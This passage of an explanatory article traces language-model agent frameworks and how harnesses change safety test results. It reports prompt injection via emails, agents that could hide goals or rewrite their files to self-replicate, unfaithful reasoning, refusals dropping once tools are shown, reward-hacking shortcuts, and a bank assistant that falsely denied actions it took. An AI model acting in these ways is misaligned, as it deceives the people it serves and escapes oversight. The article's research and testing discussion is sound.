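| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
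| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

One reading divides the risk by 200 and the other by about five. Arithmetic can't show which is right, because both reductions are judgments about how well the argument works. They also include a forecast that developers will choose this design over the alternatives.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system, not deliberate misuse. ChaosGPT did what its user asked, so it is not a counterexample to their argument. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that they leave out the main danger, since an agent that reliably follows instructions will also follow a criminal's instructions. He thinks progress on alignment could do more harm than good.

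In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini accepts that there may be a trade-off but rejects Yum's conclusion. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, would come from better AI even if no one solved alignment, so they shouldn't count against solving it. Yum also omitted the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent. Yum would need to show that alignment adds more risk from malicious users than it removes from uncontrolled AI, and neither of them has numbers for that.

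### Giving the goal in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument starts with how an AI system gets its goal. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding it with a score, and it's hard to write a score that captures exactly what they want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. With a language agent, the researchers could write "put the red brick on top of the blue one", and GPT-4 wouldn't treat flipping the brick as stacking it.

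Even with a suitable reward, an AI system may learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained one to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a setting with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to avoid this mistake, because a language model can reason that a key is only a means of opening a chest.

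Fowler largely agreed, but thought plain English also brought problems. The British tax lawyer Dan Neidle had asked Auto-GPT to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes. By his account, it found some and then tried to report them to the tax authority. A human assistant might have guessed that Neidle wanted them reported, or might have asked first, but Auto-GPT's instructions discouraged it from asking.

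An informal test from April 2023 suggests another way such agents could fail. The tester asked ChatGPT four times whether an AI assistant would satisfy a request to end cancer by killing all life on Earth. ChatGPT condemned the act every time, but the tester counted two of the answers as a technical yes. That would be merely pedantic in a conversation, but a harness that checks only the first few words of a reply to decide whether a plan meets the goal could approve the plan. When another user had GPT-4 sort a similar set of answers into yes and no, it put them all under no, so a more careful harness might not have this problem.

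The bigger gap in the argument is prompt injection. A system that takes its goal in English may also take a new one from an email or a web page, a risk the Lego robot never faced. A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper raised a related point. Researchers studying a similar design had earlier worried about attacks on the underlying model and proposed costly protections, and the commenter saw no such discussion in the paper.

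Herd later judged this part of the argument more favorably than his own forecasts. He thought the biggest advantage of language-model agents was that developers train the models to follow instructions as people mean them. But the sharp contrast with reinforcement learning did not last, because developers went on to use that method to teach language models to reason and use tools. A badly chosen reward can now shape the model inside a language agent, however clearly the user writes the goal.

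### Reading the agent's reasoning

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example of a readable agent comes from a 2023 experiment in which 25 characters lived in a simulated town. Each had a written record of what it had observed. The program scored the entries for how recent, important and relevant they were, gave the model the highest-scoring ones, and asked it for conclusions and a plan for the day, which the program added to the record. One character, Sam Moore, decided to run in a local election and spent the day asking his neighbours for their votes, and anyone could read his reasons in his record.

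They argue that if an agent stores its plans like this, people can catch a dangerous plan before the agent carries it out, and a weaker AI system could do the checking automatically. The model itself would remain as hard to understand as a human brain, but people predict each other's behaviour from beliefs and desires without examining neurons.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider it unlikely that a future model would develop goals of its own and slip them into the plans it writes for an agent, such as a plan for a Valentine's Day party, because nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent or how the agent works. Any long-term scheme would also have to go through the agent's memory, where people could read it.

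Auto-GPT, one of their own examples, didn't fit the first half of this answer. Its system message told the model to act independently, listed the available actions, and explained how to save information for later. The second half holds up better, at least for programs like BabyAGI. Each BabyAGI call starts afresh with the goal, the task and some stored results, so a scheme that lasted more than one call would have to leave some trace in that text, though the trace could still be hard to spot in a long file.

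Auto-GPT's "thoughts" were weaker evidence because the harness ran each command without checking whether it matched the plan. The model wrote the thoughts first, so they could influence the command, but a user who approved a command because the plan sounded sensible was trusting the model to keep the two consistent.

Research by Turpin and colleagues from the same year gave a reason for doubt. They had found that GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude could be swayed by a hint in the prompt, such as the user's guess at the answer, and then produce a justification that never mentioned the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that an agent's prompts would not contain such hints, and that they had failed to reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The GPT-4 result is useful evidence, though only about one model. But in saying that prompts would not contain hints, they assume that the developer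 writes everything in the prompt. The refund assistant also reads emails from customers, which can contain hints such as "I think you'll agree this qualifies for a full refund."

Fowler's more basic worry was that a sentence might not mean the same thing to the model as to a person, even if nothing was hidden on purpose. Researchers had found strings of characters that made GPT-3 models behave strangely, and harmful text in the training data might give ordinary phrases unexpected effects. He suggested that a prompt full of references to Renaissance Italy might bring out Machiavellian behaviour. He spent a few hours trying to find a harmless-looking prompt that would do this to a simple agent and found none, though that did not rule out the possibility.

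Meanwhile, models were starting to do the reasoning that the harness had previously prompted them to do. Auto-GPT prompted GPT-4 for a plan and self-criticism because the model didn't reliably produce them otherwise. Herd had expected this kind of prompting to work better than it did. He later attributed the shortfall to training data, since people seldom write out every step of their thinking, and noted that models became much better at reasoning in steps only with specialized training, as in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

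Training models to reason changed what a reader could learn from an agent's text. BabyAGI split its work into many small calls and passed everything between them through a list or a store that the developer could inspect. A model trained to reason can do much more of the work within one call, and training that rewards right answers doesn't specifically reward clear explanations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had suggested that the safest path might be to keep a model like GPT-4 and improve its memory and tools. Developers improved the memory and tools, but they also replaced the model.

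In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to oversee frontier models. An agent's harness can still record every tool call with its arguments and result. A reviewer can use that record to see what the agent did, whatever reasons it gave, but may notice a warning sign only after the agent has acted.

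### Copying and changing the program

Fowler's other arguments were about the software around the model. Only a large company could train a model like GPT-4, but anyone who could write English could change Auto-GPT's prompts, and anyone with some programming skill and free time could improve its code. He expected people to copy the versions that were best at acting on their own, including on instructions such as "make me as much money as possible", and to pay less attention to whether those versions were safe.

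He also argued, more speculatively, that programs spread because people copy them, which can happen even when they aren't very good. An agent that slightly exaggerated its success when asked for a report would be copied more than an honest one, even if nobody wanted a dishonest agent. Developers made many versions of Auto-GPT within weeks, before it had done much useful work, which suggests that a program can spread because it seems promising, before it performs well. This doesn't show that those versions became more dangerous.

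A program in separate, readable parts is easier for people to inspect, but Fowler noted that it is also easier for the agent to change. A system that was only a neural network would have to work out which of its billions of numbers to alter, while an agent with access to its own files could simply edit the one that contains its goal or prompts. In Fowler's milder example, BabyAGI might notice that its memory ran on Pinecone's starter plan and arrange an upgrade.

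Some readers thought the discussion made these systems seem more mysterious than they are. One objected that an arrangement of calls to a language model is simply a computer program. This reader argued that we don't name ordinary programs after the operating-system functions they call, and that there is no better reason to treat this kind as an extension of the model. Another reader took a similar view of self-modification, arguing that if an agent shouldn't edit its logs or prompts, the developer can deny it access to them.

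This describes the software correctly, and it is useful in practice because permissions, logs and spending limits work on Auto-GPT as they do on any other program. But someone reading BabyAGI's 105 lines of code can tell only that there will be a list of tasks, not what will be on it, which depends on the model and on whatever the agent has read so far. Developers also have to deny the access, and as another reader replied, being able to prevent something easily doesn't mean that they will.

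*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a risk close to the one Fowler had in mind. It concerns agents like those of OpenClaw, an open-source framework that became popular in 2026. A few text files define such an agent, and anyone who can run the framework and get access to the underlying model can run the agent. To spread, the agent would only have to copy its text files to another computer, whereas a frontier model would have to steal its own weights and find powerful hardware to run them on, which is very difficult.

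Small changes to those files could then act like mutations. The versions that spread best would become more common, and an agent could also deliberately rewrite its files to spread better. Here an agent could copy itself, whereas in Fowler's account people did the copying, so an agent had to appeal to them.

*Personality Self-Replicators* describes a possible threat, not an actual outbreak. According to the post, such agents are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but they could do the sort of harm that computer viruses do and be about as hard to shut down. They are vulnerable because they depend on outside resources. If an agent uses a commercial model, the provider can cut off its access, provided that it can tell the agent's requests from everyone else's. No provider can do this to an agent that runs on a downloaded model.

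## 2023 to 2025: developers ask for more control over each step

People trying Auto-GPT for fun could tolerate an agent that wandered off task, but companies using LangChain in their products had less patience. In the summer of 2023, the LangChain team began to get a lot of negative feedback. Chase recalls complaints about hidden prompts, updates that broke existing programs, bloated packages and outdated documentation, all of which his team could fix. Users' demand for more control was harder to address. Developers could build a demonstration in a few lines with a ready-made chain, but its simple interface got in the way as soon as they needed to change something inside it.

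Octomind, a company whose agents write and repair tests for web applications, used LangChain for over a year before removing it in 2024. In *why we no longer use LangChain for building our AI agents*, Octomind engineer Fabian Both compares two short programs that translate a word into Italian. The version using OpenAI's package needs one class and one function call, while the LangChain version needs three classes and four calls. He admits the example is trivial, but by the time his team removed LangChain, they were spending as much time understanding and debugging it as building features.

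Octomind also wanted to change which tools an agent could use partway through a run, based on business rules and the model's output. LangChain offered no way to observe an agent's state from outside, so Octomind settled for a smaller feature. The lamp shop would have had the same problem if it had wanted to remove the refund tool whenever a conversation began to look suspicious.

Engineers who build systems for Microsoft's large customers raised similar objections in Microsoft's *Earning Agentic (and LangChain) Complexity* (2024). They found that an ordinary document chatbot needed four LangChain packages, one of which had 155 dependencies. An audit found no known vulnerabilities, but each dependency added third-party code to track. LangChain's updates had also forced significant rework on many of their projects. A developer who expects an update to break things has a reason to delay it,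 even when it contains a security fix, as several LangChain updates did in 2023. Microsoft has a competing framework, Semantic Kernel, though one of the engineers had strongly preferred LangChain in early 2023.

### Function calls instead of free text

One improvement came from a model provider. Programs like Auto-GPT asked for an action in a set format and then searched the model's reply for it, so a formatting error could stop the run. In OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that it had trained to recognize when a function would help and to reply with arguments that fit the developer's description of it. The reply came as JSON, a standard format for data. For the cracked lamp, the model might return something like this:

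```
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order": "4471", "amount": 38}}
```

The developer's code still runs the function and sends back the result, so Willison called this effectively an implementation of ReAct. But the structured reply was easier to check than the Python programs PALChain had to search for anything dangerous. The refund assistant's harness only has to compare a name with a short list and a number with the $50 limit.

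This advantage depends on how narrow the function is. One of OpenAI's examples takes two dates and a maximum number of customers, which ordinary code can check easily. Another takes a whole database query as text, so the JSON would be valid whether the query counted last month's orders or deleted them.

A valid tool call can still be the wrong one. OpenAI acknowledged that text returned by a tool could lead the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to rely on trusted tools and to ask the user for confirmation before the program sent an email or made a purchase. To get that confirmation, a program has to pause mid-task and wait for an answer, perhaps overnight.

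### Steps, transitions and saved state

LangChain's developers started work on LangGraph in the summer of 2023 and launched it in early 2024. It has no hidden prompts, and the developer lays out the application as a graph. Each node is a step, written as an ordinary function. The edges are the transitions between steps, and can be fixed or depend on a condition. All the nodes read and update a shared state, which for the refund assistant would include the email, the order, the proposed refund and the clerk's decision. Its graph might look like this:

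```
read_email    -> look_up_order
look_up_order -> investigate
investigate   -> ask_clerk      if it proposes a refund
investigate   -> write_reply    otherwise
ask_clerk     -> pay            if the clerk approves
ask_clerk     -> write_reply    otherwise
pay           -> write_reply
```

The "investigate" step can itself be an agent, with tools for searching orders and reading product pages but no tool for making payments. The model chooses how to investigate, while the developer's code controls what happens afterwards.

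LangGraph saves the program's state in checkpoints as it runs. If the server crashes while writing the reply, the program can resume from the last checkpoint without repeating the payment step. Programmers call this durable execution, and it predates language models. LangChain lists other products that provide it, including Temporal and Inngest.

### A refund paid twice

Suppose the assistant proposes a $38 refund for the lamp. The "ask_clerk" step calls a LangGraph function named interrupt and passes it the order number and the amount. LangGraph stops the step, saves the state under an identifier for this customer's case, and returns these details to the shop's program, which shows them to the clerk. The graph can wait indefinitely for an answer. When the clerk clicks "approve" the next morning, the shop's program calls the graph again with the same identifier and the clerk's answer.

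LangGraph doesn't continue from the line where it stopped. LangChain explains in its documentation that the step restarts from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. This time, interrupt returns the clerk's answer instead of pausing. That is harmless in the graph above, because nothing comes before the question. But a developer might have put the payment and the reply in one step, and asked the clerk to check only the email:

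```
def refund_and_reply(state):
    pay(state.order, state.amount)             # runs again on resume
    approved = interrupt(state.draft_email)    # waits for the clerk
    if approved:
        send(state.draft_email)
```

The first run pays a $38 refund and pauses. When the clerk approves the email, the step restarts and pays another $38. If the step then asked a second question, answering it would trigger a third payment. The clerk's answer causes the extra refund even though the model made no mistake.

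In the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a user asked whether running code before a pause was bad practice. Someone replied that LangGraph restarts the step on purpose when it resumes, and that work that should happen only once belongs in a separate step.

Even a separate payment step can pay twice if the server crashes before the step finishes and LangGraph then retries it. LangChain recommends using operations that have the same effect however many times they run, or checking for duplicates in the outside system. The shop could create a refund number in an earlier step, save it in the state and send it with the payment, so the payment service ignores a second request with the same number. If the payment step created the number itself, each retry would create a new one and the payment service would not detect the duplicate.

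LangGraph also matches answers to questions by their order within a step. A step might ask about the refund and then about the email. If the code skips the refund question when it restarts, the clerk's "yes" to the refund will count as approval of the email. The situation may also change during the wait, for example if another clerk refunds the customer by phone. LangChain advises checking prices, stock and policies again after a long pause.

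None of this helps if the clerk approves everything without reading it. Later studies measured this problem, and security researchers also found flaws in the checkpoints.

### Do developers need a framework?

In December 2024 Anthropic distinguished workflows, which follow paths the developer wrote in advance, from agents, in which the model directs the process. Many developers adopted this distinction. Anthropic recommended the simplest design that works, and considered a single model call with retrieval and a few examples enough for many applications. It also reported that the most successful teams it had worked with weren't using complex frameworks.

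The line between workflows and agents is blurry. Anthropic classifies a design in which one model divides a task into subtasks and hands them to other models as a workflow, though it is quite similar to BabyAGI. In *How to think about agent frameworks*, Chase (2025) preferred to ask how "agentic" a program is, because nearly all the systems he saw in production combined the two designs.

Chase was mainly answering a guide in which OpenAI argued that laying out a graph in advance becomes cumbersome as an application grows more dynamic. He replied that a tool-calling loop can be drawn as a graph too. He also thought OpenAI's kit repeated LangChain's early mistake of wrapping the model, prompt and tools in a ready-made agent, which made it hard to see exactly what text reached the model. In his experience, agents failed more often because they had the wrong context than because the model wasn't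 good enough.

Chase argued more persuasively that chains and agents both need certain features, regardless of what picks the next step. They need to save their state, recover from failures, pause for a person, and keep a record of the exact input and output of each step, which is called tracing. A framework can supply these features, though Chase accepted that some teams won't need them all and others will prefer to write their own.

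Chase's company sells a tracing product, so he has an interest in the answer. The available evidence partly supports both sides. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilot projects. Of these, 17 had built their own software that called the models directly. One team had written its own ReAct loop to avoid unnecessary dependencies, and some companies' security policies prohibited certain outside libraries. This fits Anthropic's view that the loop itself is easy to write.

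Keeping track of what the loop has done seems to be harder. Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026) surveyed 554 people who use agents and found that the most common obstacle to using more of them was tracking state, followed by debugging. Temporal sells software for tracking state, so this finding calls for some caution. Still, the double refund shows how easily a developer could get state tracking wrong.

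LangChain 1.0, released in October 2025, was meant to give developers both an easy start and control. Chase's team rebuilt the library around the tool-calling loop and ran it on LangGraph, which provided the checkpoints and pauses. They also added middleware, code that a developer inserts at set points in the loop, such as before a model call or around a tool call. The shop could use it to remove card numbers from the context, hold every refund for the clerk, or withdraw the refund tool after one payment. Octomind had wanted a feature like this two years earlier. The new version broke so much existing code that LangChain kept the old library available as langchain-classic.

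### Teams of agents and vendors' kits

Other frameworks divided the work among several agents. In AutoGen, from Microsoft Research, the agents send each other messages, while in CrewAI the developer gives each agent a role and a set of tasks. The shop could have one agent read complaints, another check them against the returns policy and a third issue refunds. This keeps each prompt short, and the agent that reads untrusted emails doesn't need permission to issue refunds. But a misleading email could still affect the messages that agent sends to the others.

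Information can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. If the first agent reports that the customer wants a refund but leaves out that she would rather have a new lamp, the other agents won't have that information. In June 2025 Cognition, which makes a coding agent, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents", just as Anthropic was describing how it had built a research system from several agents. LangChain's *In the Loop* called the titles "seemingly opposite". The disagreement may partly come from the kind of work. Several agents can search for different facts independently, but two agents that edit the same program may make incompatible choices.

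Microsoft's engineers reported in 2024 that customers often chose multi-agent designs before testing whether they needed them. On recent projects, however, customers had explicitly avoided agents, which they considered too risky or unreliable for production.

Large vendors then began offering their own kits. By April 2025, OpenAI had its Agents SDK and Google had its Agent Development Kit. Microsoft later combined AutoGen and Semantic Kernel into a single framework. OpenAI's kit includes "handoffs", in which one agent passes a task to another. Chase liked this feature despite his other criticisms.

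A company that gets its model and framework from the same provider has fewer suppliers to deal with when something goes wrong, but may find it harder to leave. At a London conference in October 2026, Chase urged companies to keep control of their harness so that they could change models, as reported in Observer's *A.I. Agent Architect Harrison Chase Wants Companies to Own Their Intelligence* (2026). His advice also promotes LangChain, which sells software that works with any provider's models.

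### What developers use in 2026

No framework clearly leads. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), based on an April survey of about 1,100 developers and other professionals, puts LangChain first among agent frameworks at 22 percent. OpenClaw follows at 17 percent, and LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK have 14 percent each. OpenAI's products came first in Temporal's April–May survey. The two surveys recruited people differently, and Temporal included only people who already used agents.

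LangChain reports more than a billion total downloads, but this is a poor measure of how many people use it, because automated systems often download a package again each time they build or test a program.

Ready-made coding agents are more popular than any of these frameworks. In Stack Overflow's survey, 61 percent had recently used GitHub Copilot and 51 percent had used Claude Code. Vendors write most of the harness for these products, so developers mainly choose settings and permissions.

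The share of survey respondents who use agents at work rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 59 percent in 2026, but 63 percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. About two-thirds preferred a single agent to several.

Pan and colleagues found similar caution among companies that build agents. Of the 20 teams they studied, 16 used structured workflows. In one workflow for insurance approvals, the agent always looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed the medical need and then identified risks, but it could decide how to carry out each step. In a separate survey, 68 percent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their professional networks and finished in November 2025, so their figures are a rough guide to practice at that time.

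### Letting the model choose the next step

The chain version of the refund assistant has only a few paths, and the shop can test each one. An agent with three tools and a limit of ten calls has 3⁰ + 3¹ + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573 possible sequences of calls, not counting different arguments. Most will never occur, but nobody can test them all. Microsoft's engineers saw accuracy and response time vary widely in the agents of 2024, partly because one request could lead to many model calls. Compounding errors like those in Auto-GPT are also harder to catch when the developer doesn't know which step comes next.

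A graph can make the most important steps predictable again. In the LangGraph version, the model may investigate in any order, but every refund has to go through "ask_clerk". A reviewer can confirm this from a few lines of code, and it holds for any model and any email, as long as no other tool can move money. If someone later gave the "investigate" step a tool for issuing store credit, the clerk would no longer see every payout.

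Tracing works on both chains and agents, but an agent's trace is harder to interpret. If a chain wrongly closes a case, the developer can compare each step with what the code was supposed to do. If an agent closes a case after reading a seller's product page, the trace shows the order of events but doesn't prove that the page caused the decision. Checkpoints let the developer test this by going back to the moment before the agent read the page, deleting a suspicious sentence and running the rest again. The developer has to repeat the test several times because the model's output varies, and use fake tools so that the test doesn't pay or email anyone.

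In return, the agent can handle cases that nobody planned for, such as the customer with two orders. This flexibility also makes the program depend more on how a particular model behaves. One team studied by Pan and colleagues had to keep an old model running alongside its replacement because the upgrade could break its agent's workflows. A new model can disrupt a chain too, but in an agent it can also change which steps run and in what order.

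Chase expected the simple loop to be enough mainly for tasks the model had been heavily trained on, such as coding. Programmers can also check an agent's code by running tests. He thought customer support varied too much between companies for one generic agent to handle well. Support work is also harder to check, since a mistaken refund may go unnoticed until someone reviews the accounts.

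## 2023 to 2026: how the surrounding software changes safety test results

A model's provider has usually tested it before the lamp shop builds anything on it, for example by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. In many such tests, the model only receives a prompt and writes a reply. The refund assistant adds a returns policy, customers' emails, tools and a loop, none of which were in the provider's test.

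The added software can make the model more capable, so that it completes tasks it would have failed in the test. It can also change which requests the model accepts and which rules it breaks. These effects are separate. For example, a better search tool could make an agent more useful to a fraudster without changing how often the model refuses his requests.

### The same model with better software

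In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a browser or putting it in a harness. They estimated that the original training would have needed over five times as much computing power to match the gain from most techniques, and over 20 times as much for some. The techniques were also fairly cheap, so many people other than the provider could add them after release, and the provider's tests can't include techniques invented later.

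*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced an interface that helps a language model find, edit and test code. An agent using it solved 12.5 percent of SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from GitHub. The best earlier result, from models that couldn't interact with the code, was far lower.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger comparison, with nine models, nine benchmarks and 21,730 runs, at a total cost of about $40,000. Harnesses built for the task beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific results and in 11 of 12 on a coding test. In web browsing, Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI's models with another. Two combinations of model and harness that scored within two percentage points of each other cost $171 and $1,577, though they differed in both model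 and harness.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on a coding benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks differed between harnesses by the equivalent of four tasks, though random variation alone could account for about two of them.

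In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation by running seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three coding harnesses and repeating runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13 percent of tasks, the same share as an unchanged rerun. Changing the model altered the outcome of 26 percent.

No harness was consistently best. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one Qwen model, but 14 points above one of them with a DeepSeek model on a different set of tasks. Its deficit with the Qwen model seems to have come partly from not asking the model to continue when a reply reached its length limit. Costs differed by under 10 percent for some models and by three to four times for another. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, similarly found gaps of 0 to 8 points in success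 but up to 40-fold differences in tokens per solved task.

Well-developed coding harnesses therefore seem to differ little on average, but a harness that lacks something the task needs can score much lower. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. A provider that tested for dangerous abilities with the minimal version could badly underestimate what a determined user would get the model to do.

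### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, and gave them simulated tools to carry out the tasks. It also tested them on similar requests that needed only a chat reply. GPT-4o refused 50.0 percent of the agent tasks and 72.7 percent of the chat requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 88.6 percent and 95.5 percent. The two sets were not identical, so differences in wording could explain part of the gap.

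Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept each AgentHarm request the same and changed only the instructions and tools around it. These are the refusal rates for five of their eight models, in percent:

| Model | Chat only | Agent-style instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to call a tool |
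|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 67.3 |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little consistent difference, but refusals fell once it was shown the tools. The size of that drop is uncertain because the scoring method changed at the same point, from a second model that judged replies to a program that checked for the relevant tool calls. This change doesn't affect the further drop in the last column.

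Newer models may narrow the gap, but the results from Rodríguez and colleagues can't establish a trend. Gemma 4 12B is newer than the Llama models and lost the least, although Gemma 4 31B lost about as much as Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers didn't compare two generations from the same developer, and they turned off the models' reasoning where they could. They also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026.

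Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. When they gave five open models tools and a matching request, the models made forbidden tool calls in 10 to 52 percent of these cases, depending on the model. The matching request also named the tools to use, so here too the wording changed along with the setting.

The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, can matter as much as the tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six frontier models the same tools and improper requests but varied a few sentences of the system prompt. With neutral wording, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31 percent of runs. The rate rose to 73 percent with instructions to check that each action was authorized, and fell to 16 percent with encouragement to use tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates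 under the same three prompts were 80, 95 and 74 percent.

Much of Claude's lead came from the 74 percent of neutral runs in which it used no tools. When the models made at least one call under neutral wording, all six avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time. A refund assistant that never opens an order would score very well on this measure, even though it would be useless to the shop.

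A harness can also improve a model's behavior. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes an agent with an added safety check and an explicit option to refuse. With these additions, GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from refusing none of the harmful tasks to refusing over 90 percent, and they still completed most legitimate tasks. Some of this increase may have occurred because the original version had no proper way to refuse.

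Other behaviors changed less. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often agents raised their scores by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. Moving GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a shared harness had no statistically significant effect on either model's rate of shortcuts.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked six models questions about bias, truthfulness and similar matters, with and without a harness. On average, 75.9 percent of answers were safe without a harness, compared with about 75 percent in two of the harnesses and 68.6 percent in a third. The third harness split each question into parts and usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so it may have changed what the test measured. Its effect also varied widely between models. On a test of whether models simply agree with the user, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's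 by 18.8.

### A simulated bank

The experiment closest to the refund assistant is in *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) by Huyut, who works for a bank. He built a simulated bank whose assistant could refund fees, make transfers and cancel loans under a 40-section manual. Four open models each handled 156 cases in five harnesses. One harness was a chain, in which code looked up the facts and the model then made a decision. The other four were agent loops: a plain one, one that had to search for the relevant rules, one with a long customer history, and one in which a second copy of the model reviewed each action.

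The share of cases that one Qwen model handled correctly ranged from 82.1 percent in the harness with searchable rules to 93.6 percent in the harness with the reviewer. The model ranked last of four with searchable rules and first with the reviewer. For one DeepSeek model, changing the harness made no detectable difference. Across all models, the reviewer cut rule violations from 9.6 to 6.4 percent of cases without causing more wrongful refusals.

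The reviewer didn't help with the 14-day limit for cancelling a loan, probably because it made the same mistakes with dates as the model it was checking. A few lines of ordinary code could count the days correctly.

In about 26 percent of the violations, the assistant also falsely told the customer that it had not taken the action. For example, it cancelled a loan after the deadline, then wrote that it couldn't cancel because the deadline had passed. The customer's scripted follow-up message assumed a refusal, which may have encouraged these denials. Anyone who read only the conversation would have counted these violations as correct refusals, so a tester needs the record of tool calls.

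### Sixty configurations

Suppose a developer can choose among three models, four harnesses and five sets of tools, which makes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 configurations. If the provider tested each model in one harness with one set of tools, its tests cover three of them, or 5 percent. Adding a choice between two system prompts doubles the total to 120 and reduces the coverage to 2.5 percent.

If each part changed the score by a fixed amount, the developer could predict all 60 results from ten tests: one of a starting configuration, then one for each of the two other models, three other harnesses and four other tool sets.

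Huyut's results suggest how such a prediction can go wrong. Moving the manual from the prompt to a search tool raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 84.6 to 89.7 percent. The Qwen model began at 89.7 percent, so the same 5.1-point gain would have brought it to 94.8 percent, but it fell to 82.1 percent. Chance may explain part of this error, since each score comes from only 156 cases and Huyut's overall test for model-specific effects fell just short of statistical significance.

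A shop uses only one or two configurations at a time, so it doesn't have to test all 60. The cost also depends heavily on the test. One run of AgentHarm's public tasks cost about $1 to $4 with GPT-4o in 2024, so 60 runs would have cost at most $240. Sixty runs of the most expensive benchmark that Kapoor and colleagues used would cost about $27,000 at its average price.

### What to test again after a change

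Some results carry over to other models or harnesses. The shop's $50 limit, for example, is set in code, so it doesn't depend on the model. A model that miscounts days in one harness will probably do so in another, as happened in all five of Huyut's harnesses. Cartagena and Teixeira's safety instructions helped all six models, though by very different amounts.

Model rankings are less dependable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how similar the rankings are across different harnesses, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates range from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on one about reproducing research, both with wide margins of error.

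The shop should repeat all its tests after changing the model. It should also repeat some of them on a schedule, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice under the same name. After a prompt change, the most important tests are those for refusals and forbidden actions, along with ordinary refund requests to check that the assistant hasn't become too cautious.

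The shop should run the same tests when it adds a tool, even one that seems harmless, because merely showing models their tools lowered refusals. It should also check whether the new tool allows a way around an existing limit, as the store-credit tool did. Changes to memory or retrieval can also affect safety. When Huyut's assistants searched the manual but didn't find a relevant section, they broke a rule in 17.1 percent of cases, compared with 10.3 percent when they found one.

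Small tests can miss large changes. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If the assistant makes no improper payments in 300 independent test cases, it could still make them in about 1 percent of real cases, because at that rate it would have about a 5 percent chance of making none in the test (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

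### Who should run the tests

Only the provider can retrain the model, and a flaw it fixes before release is fixed for every application. It can also hire specialists to test for help with weapons or hacking, which a lamp shop can't. Liu and Han's results support focusing on the model, since changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the harness. Gringras found that the choice of harness explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in his safety results.

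But the provider doesn't know the shop's returns policy or what its tools do. For two of the four models Huyut tested, switching the harness changed the score by more than the largest gap between any two models in the same harness. A good result from the provider therefore doesn't show that the finished assistant is safe, although a bad one is reason enough to choose another model.

Testing only assembled systems would leave much of the testing to small developers, who may do it badly or not at all. Providers could help by publishing results for each model in several common harnesses with tools switched on. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends using multiple harnesses to evaluate the model itself. The shop would then know how reliably the model still refuses requests once it has tools, and could focus its own testing on refunds.

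## 2024 to 2026: third-party tools and persistent memory

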